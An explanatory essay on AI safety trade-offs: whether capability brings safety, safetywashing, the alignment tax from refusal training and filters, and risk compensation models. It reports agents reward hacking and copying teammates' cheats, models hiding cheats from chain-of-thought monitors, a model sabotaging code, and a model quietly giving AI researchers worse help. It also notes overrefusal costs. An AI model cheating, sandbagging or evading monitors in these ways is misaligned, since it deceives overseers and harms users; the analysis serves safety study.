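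Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave aside problems that bigger models will solve anyway and work on those that will persist. This is sensible if models improve before people give them much more responsibility, but that isn't guaranteed. For example, a model that makes half as many mistakes but manages ten times as much money can still lose five times as much.

### Results for newer models

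The models in the 2024 study are long out of date, and later studies have found a weaker link between capability and good behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models working as agents would take dangerous actions, in areas such as hacking and spreading copies of themselves, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety, or 10% on the scale above. Its measure of general capability was scores from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which researchers had used to measure alignment in 2024. This change in how the leaderboard was used rather supports the complaint about safetywashing.

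*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) comes closest to repeating the original study on recent models. Among its first 21 models, the more capable ones tended to do worse on tests of misalignment, with a correlation of −0.45. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 models added in July 2026, and −0.16 for all 40 together. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so it could be chance and doesn't establish that developers have learned to make capable models behave better.

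The same study compared models from the same developer, which removes some of the differences in how companies train them. The average correlation with capability was −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals), and the sign varied between developers. Models from different companies also differed in safety when their capability was similar. This suggests that a developer's choices have a large effect on how its models behave, whatever their capability.

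Safety may not be a single quality that these studies can measure. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzed the 2024 data and found that, apart from three jailbreak tests, many safety benchmarks with low correlations with capability also had little correlation with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar pattern across 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order, while tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often did not.

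That makes safetywashing easier, because a company can pick the test on which its model does best, and nobody can refute the company by pointing to an overall safety score. The tests can still be good, since a concept like bias can have several independent parts.

### Which agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tests measures reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check or reach a goal by illegitimate means. The tracker lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

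The scenarios are meant to resemble ordinary work. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes this example and reports the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and the four open-weight models from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

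GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models on the market, and a customer who chose it for its ability would also get the agent least likely to cheat. A capable model can therefore behave well, which supports the view that safety and capability are complements.

These results do not establish that capability causes good conduct. The best models come from two companies that may train against cheating more than the others do. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times as often as Opus 5.5, but greater capability, changes in training, or both could explain the improvement. A highly capable model may also cheat less because it can do the tasks honestly, in which case it might cheat more on harder tasks.

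The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting prompt injection.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps its test questions secret so that they don't end up in training data. This makes it harder for developers to raise their scores without changing how their models behave, but also harder for outsiders to check the tests.

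Even an accurate score for one agent may not apply to a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated once they had seen a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

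The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had also been sharing their work on a message board. So a company that plans to use hundreds of agents together can't rely on a low cheating rate measured by testing one agent at a time.

### The objection that useful safety work speeds up AI

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think safety researchers should avoid work that makes AI more useful. Useful products bring in revenue, which pays for bigger models and attracts competitors. If capabilities then advance faster than safety, the research has done more harm than good, even if it made every model it was applied to safer. This concern is separate from the worry that developers will take bigger risks because their models seem safer.

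Training with human feedback is the usual example of safety work that also makes AI more capable. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022 and had about 100 million monthly users by January, according to the bank UBS. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had added around $10 billion to investment in AI, and attributed at least half of that effect to human feedback.

Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, thinks it made much less difference. In his view, ChatGPT took off because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it much easier to try, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He argued that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed training with human feedback anyway once there was money in it. He guessed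 that his own work in those years had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Ouyang and colleagues, who included Christiano, found a bigger gap between the two methods than "nearly as well" suggests. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a version that had only learned to imitate written answers. But this doesn't show how many people would have used a slightly worse chatbot, and quite possibly most would have.

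The argument that somebody else would have developed training from human feedback is also a problem for Christiano, because it implies that both the harm and the safer models would have come anyway. He answers that starting early gave researchers more time to work on the next problem. Several more ambitious ideas for supervising AI use the same techniques. In one, called debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide which is right. Researchers would also struggle to study how a model learns to fool its human evaluators before anyone has trained a model to please them.

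Christiano also doubts that holding back would have gained much useful time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and investment would then have risen faster when they found out. He expects most of the valuable safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous. A delay in 2022 followed by a rush later could leave them with less time at that stage.

The two sides ended up closer than their rhetoric suggests. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have increased investment in AI by 2% to 5%, and guessed that its release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. His critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, but was at least as worried about ChatGPT drawing Google and Microsoft into a race. An estimate in weeks doesn't measure that harm, because an extra competitor can make every developer less careful for years.

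Christiano thinks a research project on human feedback is justified only if there is an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as a model giving wrong answers that its supervisors can't detect. Making a chatbot more pleasant to talk to wouldn't qualify, and companies already have good reason to pay for that themselves.

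## Safety measures that cost performance, and capability gains that weaken oversight

Companies have less reason to pay for safety work when it makes their products slower, more expensive or less helpful. The safety tax, which many researchers call the alignment tax, is the lost performance or speed, added expense, or delay that results from using a safety measure.

Capability gains can also reduce safety, because developers may lose ways of supervising models as the models improve. Some training that appears to make a model safer only makes its cheating harder to detect.

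### Forms of the safety tax

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it worse at mathematics, and it may also refuse a chemist's harmless question about pesticides. Using a second model to check every message takes more computing power. A product that spends two more months in testing earns nothing during that time. All of these can cost the developer sales.

Lost sales mostly result from the other losses, so adding everything up would count some of them twice. The losses also fall on different people. The developer pays for the computing, but a false refusal mostly hurts the chemist. A developer that looks only at its own accounts won't notice her loss unless she cancels her subscription.

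Developers can reduce one form of the tax by increasing another. A broad filter takes less time to build than a precise one but blocks many harmless requests, so a company in a hurry can release its product earlier if it accepts that customers will have more of those requests refused. Someone who measured only the delay would conclude that the tax was close to zero.

### Training reasoning models to refuse

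Ouyang and colleagues found an alignment tax when they made InstructGPT. Training with reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into this training removed much of the loss.

Safety training may reduce performance more in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) started with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that gave harmful answers to about 60% of harmful requests, then trained it on one of two sets of examples. Each example in the first set, DirectRefusal, had a harmful request, one sentence of reasoning about why the model should not answer, and a refusal. This training cut harmful answers to under 1%, but the model's average accuracy on mathematics and science tests fell by about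 31 points. Training on the other set, SafeChain, which contained longer reasoning, lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to about 31% of harmful requests.

The larger loss may plausibly have come from training on one-sentence reasoning, since hard mathematics problems need much longer reasoning. Better examples seem to reduce the loss. For *STAR-1*, Zijun Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 examples for quality and variety, with reasoning based on written safety policies. Training on them improved models' safety scores by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and lowered reasoning scores by an average of 1.1% across five. The two papers used different models and tests, so the gap between 31 and 1.1 is only a rough guide to how much better examples help. Both papers also added safety training to models that had already learned to reason,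 and a large developer that trains for safety and reasoning together might lose less performance.

### Filters on requests and answers

A developer can add filters to a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic did this with classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary traffic. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, a large expense for a company with millions of users.

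Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced both computing use and unnecessary refusals. A lightweight check of the model's internal signals screens all traffic, and a more compute-intensive classifier examines only what that check flags as suspicious. This took about one-fortieth of the computing needed to run a full classifier on every exchange, and the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

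### The weaker model behind Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos-class model only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with new filters. When the filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice.

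Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had made the filters cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and they sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had just joined Anthropic, admitted the filters were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The 5% figure includes requests that the filters were right to catch, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It is also an average, and some users have far more of their tasks diverted than others. Suppose Fable completes 80% of tasks and Opus completes 60%. If the filters divert 5% of all tasks to Opus, the overall success rate falls only from 80% to 79%. But a biologist who has 90% of her tasks diverted succeeds 62% of the time, so she has little reason to pay for Fable. If the filters refused those tasks outright, her success rate would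 be 8%.

Whether the public gained depends on the baseline. Biologists lost a lot compared with an unfiltered Fable, but Anthropic had said it would not release models this capable to everyone until it had strong enough safeguards. Compared with April, when hardly anyone could use such a model, even biologists were no worse off, and most other people gained.

The filters also seem to have worked reasonably well. They stopped Fable from making any progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, though nobody was trying to evade them in those tests. In over 1,000 hours, an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any request, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short initial test.

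According to Silicon Canals, when Fable 5 detected someone working on the development of frontier language models, it gave them worse help without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reversed the policy after a backlash from researchers, developers and policy experts. Researchers who didn't know about the restriction could mistake a weakened answer for the best Fable could do. A visible switch to another model at least lets them go elsewhere.

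Six months later, some of the performance loss remains. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the company updated its biology filter in August and that blocked biology requests may now go to the newer Opus 5. But Anthropic still doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development, and it tells users to expect frequent model switching even on routine cybersecurity work. It can also charge for biology requests that the filter blocks before Fable has written anything. The charge is meant to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but a scientist with a harmless question may be charged too.

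### Is the tax falling?

A given safeguard now reduces performance less than it used to. Filters need much less computing power and block fewer ordinary requests than in early 2025, and careful safety training can preserve most of a model's reasoning ability.

The total performance lost to safeguards may still be rising, because more capable models need more safeguards. Anthropic used to block only a narrow range of requests about biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough for Fable 5, so it extended the filter to most of biology and chemistry. A filter with half as many false alarms per topic still produces more in total if it covers ten times as many topics.

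No published figure combines the forms of the tax into an industry-wide trend. The 0.05% for the newer classifiers is the rate of refusals in ordinary traffic, while the 5% for Fable is the share of sessions with at least one switch. Together they show that cheaper filters haven't eliminated the tax, but because they measure different things, they don't prove that it rose a hundredfold.

### How much safety a developer will buy

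Safeguards that reduce performance less help only if developers adopt them. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a simple model of that decision. In this model, a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk the most for the usefulness lost.

Suppose a developer will accept a delay of up to 10 days and can choose from three measures. The numbers are invented, and the reductions in risk add together.

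| Measure | Delay | Reduction in risk | Reduction per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 2 days | 4 points | 2.0 |
| Filter | 8 days | 8 points | 1.0 |
| Extra testing | 15 days | 9 points | 0.6 |

The developer adopts the monitor and the filter, which together reach its 10-day limit on delay and reduce the risk by 12 points. If somebody persuaded the developer to accept a 25-day delay, it could add the extra testing, and all three measures would reduce the risk by 21 points. Engineers could achieve the same reduction within the 10-day limit by cutting the filter's delay to 3 days and the testing's to 5.

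The model fits well for a developer that cares about safety as much as its critics do but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. For such a developer, progress in capability can increase the safety budget, because a company with a bigger lead gains less from each extra day of speed and can give up more days for safety. Redwood Research expects this effect to be fairly weak in practice, because advances spread quickly between companies.

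The model also fits some developers that care less about safety. Suppose some engineers threaten to quit unless the company takes more care, and the company agrees to concessions up to a certain cost. If the engineers can choose the concessions, they will pick the ones that add the most safety per unit of cost.

A bigger safety budget isn't always better. If a developer's delay lets a more reckless rival get ahead, the public is safer only if the risk from the developer falls by more than the risk from the rival grows. A developer that already weighs both risks correctly should stop when further delay would no longer reduce the total risk. Pushing it to go further would do harm, although better safety measures would still help. Asking for a bigger budget makes more sense when a developer gives too little weight to the harm it could cause.

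Redwood Research thinks the model fails when developers adopt measures to satisfy a third party with different beliefs or priorities, such as a regulator, the public, or employees who haven't thought much about the problem. Measures that are easy to explain or check then have an advantage over those that reduce risk the most. In the example, suppose a regulator demands a long published report that takes 10 days and reduces the risk by 1 point. If the developer still accepts only 10 days of delay, it drops the monitor and the filter, and the risk falls by 1 point instead of 12.

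A law could try to avoid this by limiting the total risk and letting developers find the cheapest way to meet the limit. Redwood Research doubts that this would work for the risk of AI taking control from humans, because it expects companies' risk assessments to be inaccurate. It advises people who rely on outside pressure to consider political feasibility and to favour measures that would work even at a company with little interest in making them succeed. This advice is sensible, but it means the measures a law can enforce may not be the ones with the lowest tax.

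### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can supervise a reasoning model by monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests might write that changing the tests would be easier. A monitor that reads this text can catch the cheating even if the finished program looks fine.

Penalising such plans during training can teach a model either to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it, because both avoid the penalty and training strengthens whichever works.

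Google found that, in its own training, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to models' written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as a reason for not penalising what models write in their reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

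During the run, features of the model's solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common. Its use of terms related to hacking, in the sense of cheating on a task, fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of cheats it did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start the figures would be roughly these:

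| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent cheats | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, cheats the model did not mention quadrupled, while those it openly mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% fall was in incriminating words, and the model could simply have used fewer of them for each cheat. Counting those words would therefore have been a badly misleading way to measure how often the model cheated.

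In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably explains the difference, although the evidence comes from small runs at one company.

Mild penalties on a model's reasoning can make coding agents both more capable and better behaved. A developer that avoids these penalties altogether to keep a way of checking the model may therefore give up real improvements, which is also a safety tax.

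Avoiding direct penalties on a model's reasoning may not be enough either. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes how training can put pressure on the reasoning without scoring it. If training rewards final answers for looking good to a judge, the reasoning may change as well, because the same parts of the network often produce both. Developers can also make the reasoning less useful for detecting cheating by using it to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. Over many training runs, they may remove every kind of cheating that appears in the reasoning and leave the kinds that don't.

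### Visible reasoning as models improve

Even a developer that avoids all this pressure may find that its models' reasoning becomes less informative. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight might change, and warned that the foundations of that oversight were likely to erode without intervention.

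By December AISI had test results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. One of them is a model's need to write down its reasoning to solve hard problems, which lets a monitor read complicated plans before the model carries them out. If the model can work out such a plan internally, the monitor may see nothing until the model acts.

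AISI tested whether models could solve mathematics problems without showing any working. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those estimated to take about 6 minutes. Planning sabotage may require a different kind of thinking from mathematics, so the test doesn't establish how much harm a model could plan without writing anything down.

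Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often models hide things without being told to.

If models continue to rely less on written reasoning as they become more capable, developers won't be able to keep that reasoning informative just by being careful with penalties. Making models more useful would then also make them harder to supervise.

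The decline isn't perfectly steady. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, could control its written reasoning better than any model available in October 2026. Nobody noticed when Google released it, because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet. A developer's choices seem to matter as well as general capability, and a weakness in oversight can exist long before anyone has a test for it.

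UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still describes monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm. Monitors can read an agent's actions as well as its reasoning, but a monitor that sees only actions has less time to respond because it can't see the agent's plan in advance.

### When a measured safety gain is real

If a developer catches its model cheating less often, the model may be cheating less or hiding it better, or the monitor may have become worse. To tell which, the developer needs at least one measure of the harm itself that its training doesn't affect. Google discovered its problem because it examined the model's solutions as well as its words. If it then trained models to avoid the suspicious features of those solutions, it would need another independent check.

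The test also has to resemble the work the model will do. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still behaved badly when it worked as an agent, so a developer that ran only the chat tests would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

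When the evidence comes from a model's written reasoning, somebody has to check that monitoring it still works. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists a chain of five conditions that must all hold, ending with the monitor catching the harm. The monitor might miss the harm because it is too weak, it colludes with the model, or the model evades it. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. The framework therefore calls for a separate indicator for each condition, so that the developer can see where in the chain monitoring first failed.

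*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two simpler checks: whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. Poor results are an early warning, but good results are weaker evidence because neither check establishes that the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

Comparisons should also hold capability fixed, since scores on many safety benchmarks rise with it. They should account for the model's usefulness too. A model that refuses twice as many requests will probably give fewer dangerous answers, but some of that improvement comes from answering fewer requests of any kind, so the tests should include harmless requests to measure how much.

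A gain for one developer may not be a gain for the public. If a filter stops someone from getting help with a cyberattack, but a rival's model gives them the same help an hour later, the filter has improved the first developer's record without making the victim safer. Fable's filters protect the public most where Fable can do something dangerous that other available models can't.

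## Why safer technology can lead to more risk-taking

The filters on Claude Fable 5 made each conversation safer, but they also made Anthropic willing to give many more people a much more capable model. Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous.

Risk compensation can cancel some or all of a safety measure's benefit, or even outweigh it. Suppose better brakes halve the chance of a crash per mile. If people then drive 50% further, crashes fall by only a quarter. If they drive twice as far, the number of crashes stays the same, and if they drive three times as far, it rises by half.

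This is different from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because somebody else, such as an insurer, will pay for the damage.

### Seat belts and racing cars

The idea became famous through a 1975 study of car safety by the economist Sam Peltzman. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices, but Peltzman found that the rules hadn't reduced deaths. They seemed to have saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers felt safer and took less care.

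Most later studies found that the devices did save lives. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes and estimated that federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. It also found fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of Peltzman's result. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but much larger gains from engineering. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign that drivers compensated by taking more risks.

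Seat belt laws offer a better test because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the federal road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. If belts had made drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. The main estimates showed no such rise, although some estimates that gave more weight to populous states did.

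Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that most research on road safety can't measure risk compensation. Crash tests suggested that seat belts cut the risk of a fatal accident by 45%, but these tests don't measure changes in how people drive. Police records cover only drivers who crashed, so they can't show how many accidents a device prevented or encouraged. Comparisons between states avoid these problems, though they can answer only a few questions. The criticism therefore applies more to the 1981 study than to the research on belt laws. Maheshri and Winston also cite their earlier finding that riskier driving seemed to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes, so the size of the effect may depend on the device.

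Risk compensation seems to be stronger in motor racing, where going slightly faster can win a race. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock car series. Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and accidents rose but total injuries fell, according to Jayski's *Study* (2007). Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule increased the danger to spectators and pit crews, an externality. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers offset about all of the benefit of safety changes between 1963 and 1973, leaving driver casualties unchanged on average.

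### One lab with no rivals

Redwood Research's model of a fixed safety budget assumes that a developer uses cheaper safety measures to increase safety, but a developer could instead use them to build something more dangerous. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simple model to show when this would happen even without competition.

In the model, a lab deploys an AI system that either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. Three quantities matter:

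- *C* is capability, including how widely the lab deploys the system. Each extra unit adds 1 to the lab's payoff if there is no catastrophe.
- *S* is the amount of safety work done by people outside the lab.
- *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe, which has a payoff of 0.

The chance of survival is

P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. Survival is certain if the lab deploys nothing. It becomes less likely as capability rises, but safety work slows the decline. The lab's expected payoff is the chance of survival times what it gets if everyone survives:

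U = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the second part by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first by a proportion of 1/S. The lab does best where the two are equal, so C + k = S, or C = S − k. If S is less than k, the lab deploys nothing. Otherwise, putting C = S − k into the first formula gives

P = e^(−1 + k/S)

The effect of more safety work therefore depends on k:

| Safety work (S) | Survival if k = −1 | Survival if k = 0 | Survival if k = 1 |
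|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 61% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% | 47% |
| 8 | 32% | 37% | 42% |

If k is 0, the lab thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe. It uses every improvement in safety to increase capability, and the chance of survival stays at 37%. If k is negative, the lab thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe, and safety work makes survival more likely. But most people would rather live without advanced AI than die. That makes k positive, so safety work reduces the chance of survival.

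With k = 1 and S = 1, the lab deploys nothing because it has too much to lose. More safety work gives it a reason to start deploying, and so to take some risk. Similarly, if aircraft were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first ones, few people would die in plane crashes because few would fly.

Trammell explains the result by noting that safety work reduces how much survival a lab must give up for a given capability. A lab that insists on a 90% chance of survival can have a capability of 0.21 when S is 2 and 0.42 when S is 4. The lab is like a shopper choosing between carrots (capability) and potatoes (survival) after an invention has made carrots cheaper. The shopper will probably buy more carrots, but may buy more or fewer potatoes. Funding safety work to improve survival is therefore like funding better carrot farming to get people to eat potatoes. When k is positive, the lab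 is so willing to trade survival for capability that it ends up with a lower chance of survival.

The result also holds for some other survival formulas. If survival is 1 − C²/S and k is 0, the lab chooses C = √(S/3), and survival stays at 67% however much safety work others do. However, the result depends on safety work helping at high levels of capability as well as low ones. Work that made modest systems much safer but did little for the most powerful ones would give the lab less reason to build the powerful ones.

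### Limits, mistakes and delays

In the model, the lab can gain without limit from more capability, which no real developer can do. Suppose instead that it gains nothing from capability above 3. With k = 1, it reaches that level when S is 4, where its chance of survival is 47%. At higher values of S, it has no reason to add capability, so its chance of survival rises to 69% when S is 8 and 90% when S is 30.

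Aviation followed a similar path. Early improvements persuaded people to fly, which led to more crashes, and later ones made each flight much safer. Flying recklessly would have saved passengers only a few minutes and a little money. Trammell suspects this also explains why risk compensation is stronger in racing than on ordinary roads. Most drivers already go about as fast as they want to, while racing drivers would go faster if it were safer.

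A developer takes more risk in response to better safety only if fear of an accident is holding it back. One reader of Trammell's post doubted that this was true of AI labs. If they're already going as fast as they can, safety work is simply good. Trammell agreed that labs weren't showing much restraint at the time, but thought this could well change as AI became more dangerous.

Overestimating a safety method can make the problem worse. The lab with k = 1 and S = 2 chooses a capability of 1 and has a 61% chance of survival. If it believes a new safety method has doubled S to 4, it will raise its capability to 3. Its chance of survival then falls to 47% if the method works and to 22% if the method does nothing. Safetywashing can therefore do harm even if the work it describes is harmless, because a developer may believe its own exaggerated claims. Underestimating a safety method makes people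 safer, since the lab takes less extra risk.

Developers also take time to respond. If S really doubles from 2 to 4 in the same example, survival first rises from 61% to 78%, because the lab hasn't yet changed its plans. It falls to 47% only when the lab deploys something more capable. Safety work is most valuable when this delay is long. But a long delay also makes risk compensation hard to measure, because a lab that hasn't changed its behavior a month after a researcher publishes a safety method may still change it later.

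The model leaves out the possibility of crowding out, where the lab does less safety work of its own because outsiders do more. This would reduce the benefit of the outside work even if the lab's capabilities stayed the same.

### When the extra risk is worth taking

A lower chance of survival doesn't necessarily make anyone worse off overall. With k = 1, the lab's expected payoff rises from 1 when S is 1 to 1.21 when S is 2 and 1.89 when S is 4. The payoff can't fall as S rises, because the lab could always keep its capability the same and benefit from the extra safety. If the lab bore all the harm, received all the benefit and judged the risk correctly, it would take extra risk only when it was worthwhile. People make the same choice when they take up flying because planes have become safer.

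An AI developer doesn't bear all the harm. If the public also values life without AI at 1 but gains only a quarter as much as the lab from each unit of capability, the public's expected payoff falls from 1 when S is 1 to 0.76 when S is 2. It recovers to 0.83 when S is 4 and returns to 1 when S is a little over 6. For values of S between 1 and that point, safety work has made the lab better off and the public worse off. The work can still be positive-sum if the lab gains more than the public loses, but it isn't a Pareto improvement.

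Another reader of the post thought that labs and safety researchers disagree mostly about how likely a catastrophe is, and much less about how much risk a given benefit would justify. If so, good evidence about the danger might persuade a lab to hold back, though it would do less to persuade one that already understands the danger but expects others to bear most of the harm.

### Adding rivals

Competition gives developers another reason to trade safety gains for performance. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) imagine that researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems do what people want, and every company learns how to use it. They ask why AI could still be as dangerous as before a few years later.

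In their model, a company can get more performance by accepting more risk. A breakthrough in safety makes each level of performance less risky, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Performance | Risk before the breakthrough | Risk after the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 12 | 25% | 15% |
| 14 | 30% | 20% |

Two companies each start at a performance of 10 with a 20% risk. After a safety breakthrough, a company without rivals might choose a performance of 12 and accept a 15% risk. But a company that chose 12 could lose its customers to a rival that chose 14. If both choose 14, neither gains on the other and the risk returns to 20%, so customers get better products but nobody is safer than before the breakthrough.

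A safety breakthrough does reduce risk if companies are already building the most capable systems they can, because they can't turn the extra safety into more performance. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, concludes from this that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, since those companies are already at the limit. When companies are holding back, a small improvement may encourage them to be more reckless, and only a very large one is sure to help. If a breakthrough also raised the limit on performance, even companies at the old limit could trade some of the added safety for performance.

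The model requires two further assumptions for competition to raise total risk above its pre-breakthrough level. The safety improvement must work at every level of performance, and a particular formula must determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this result highly unlikely in practice. An overall increase in risk arises more easily in Trammell's one-lab model because its survival formula already includes the first assumption and the lab can gain without limit. Even so, Trammell expects risk compensation usually to cancel only part of the benefit.

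In a more recent model, AI labs also offset part of a safety improvement by racing faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For this and larger improvements, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

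The labs speed up because better safety research leaves less danger for an extra month of delay to remove. But when Gan makes safety research a quarter less productive, a month of delay achieves too little to be worth the wait. The labs then put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89%. So the model doesn't support the idea that withholding safety research would force labs to slow down.

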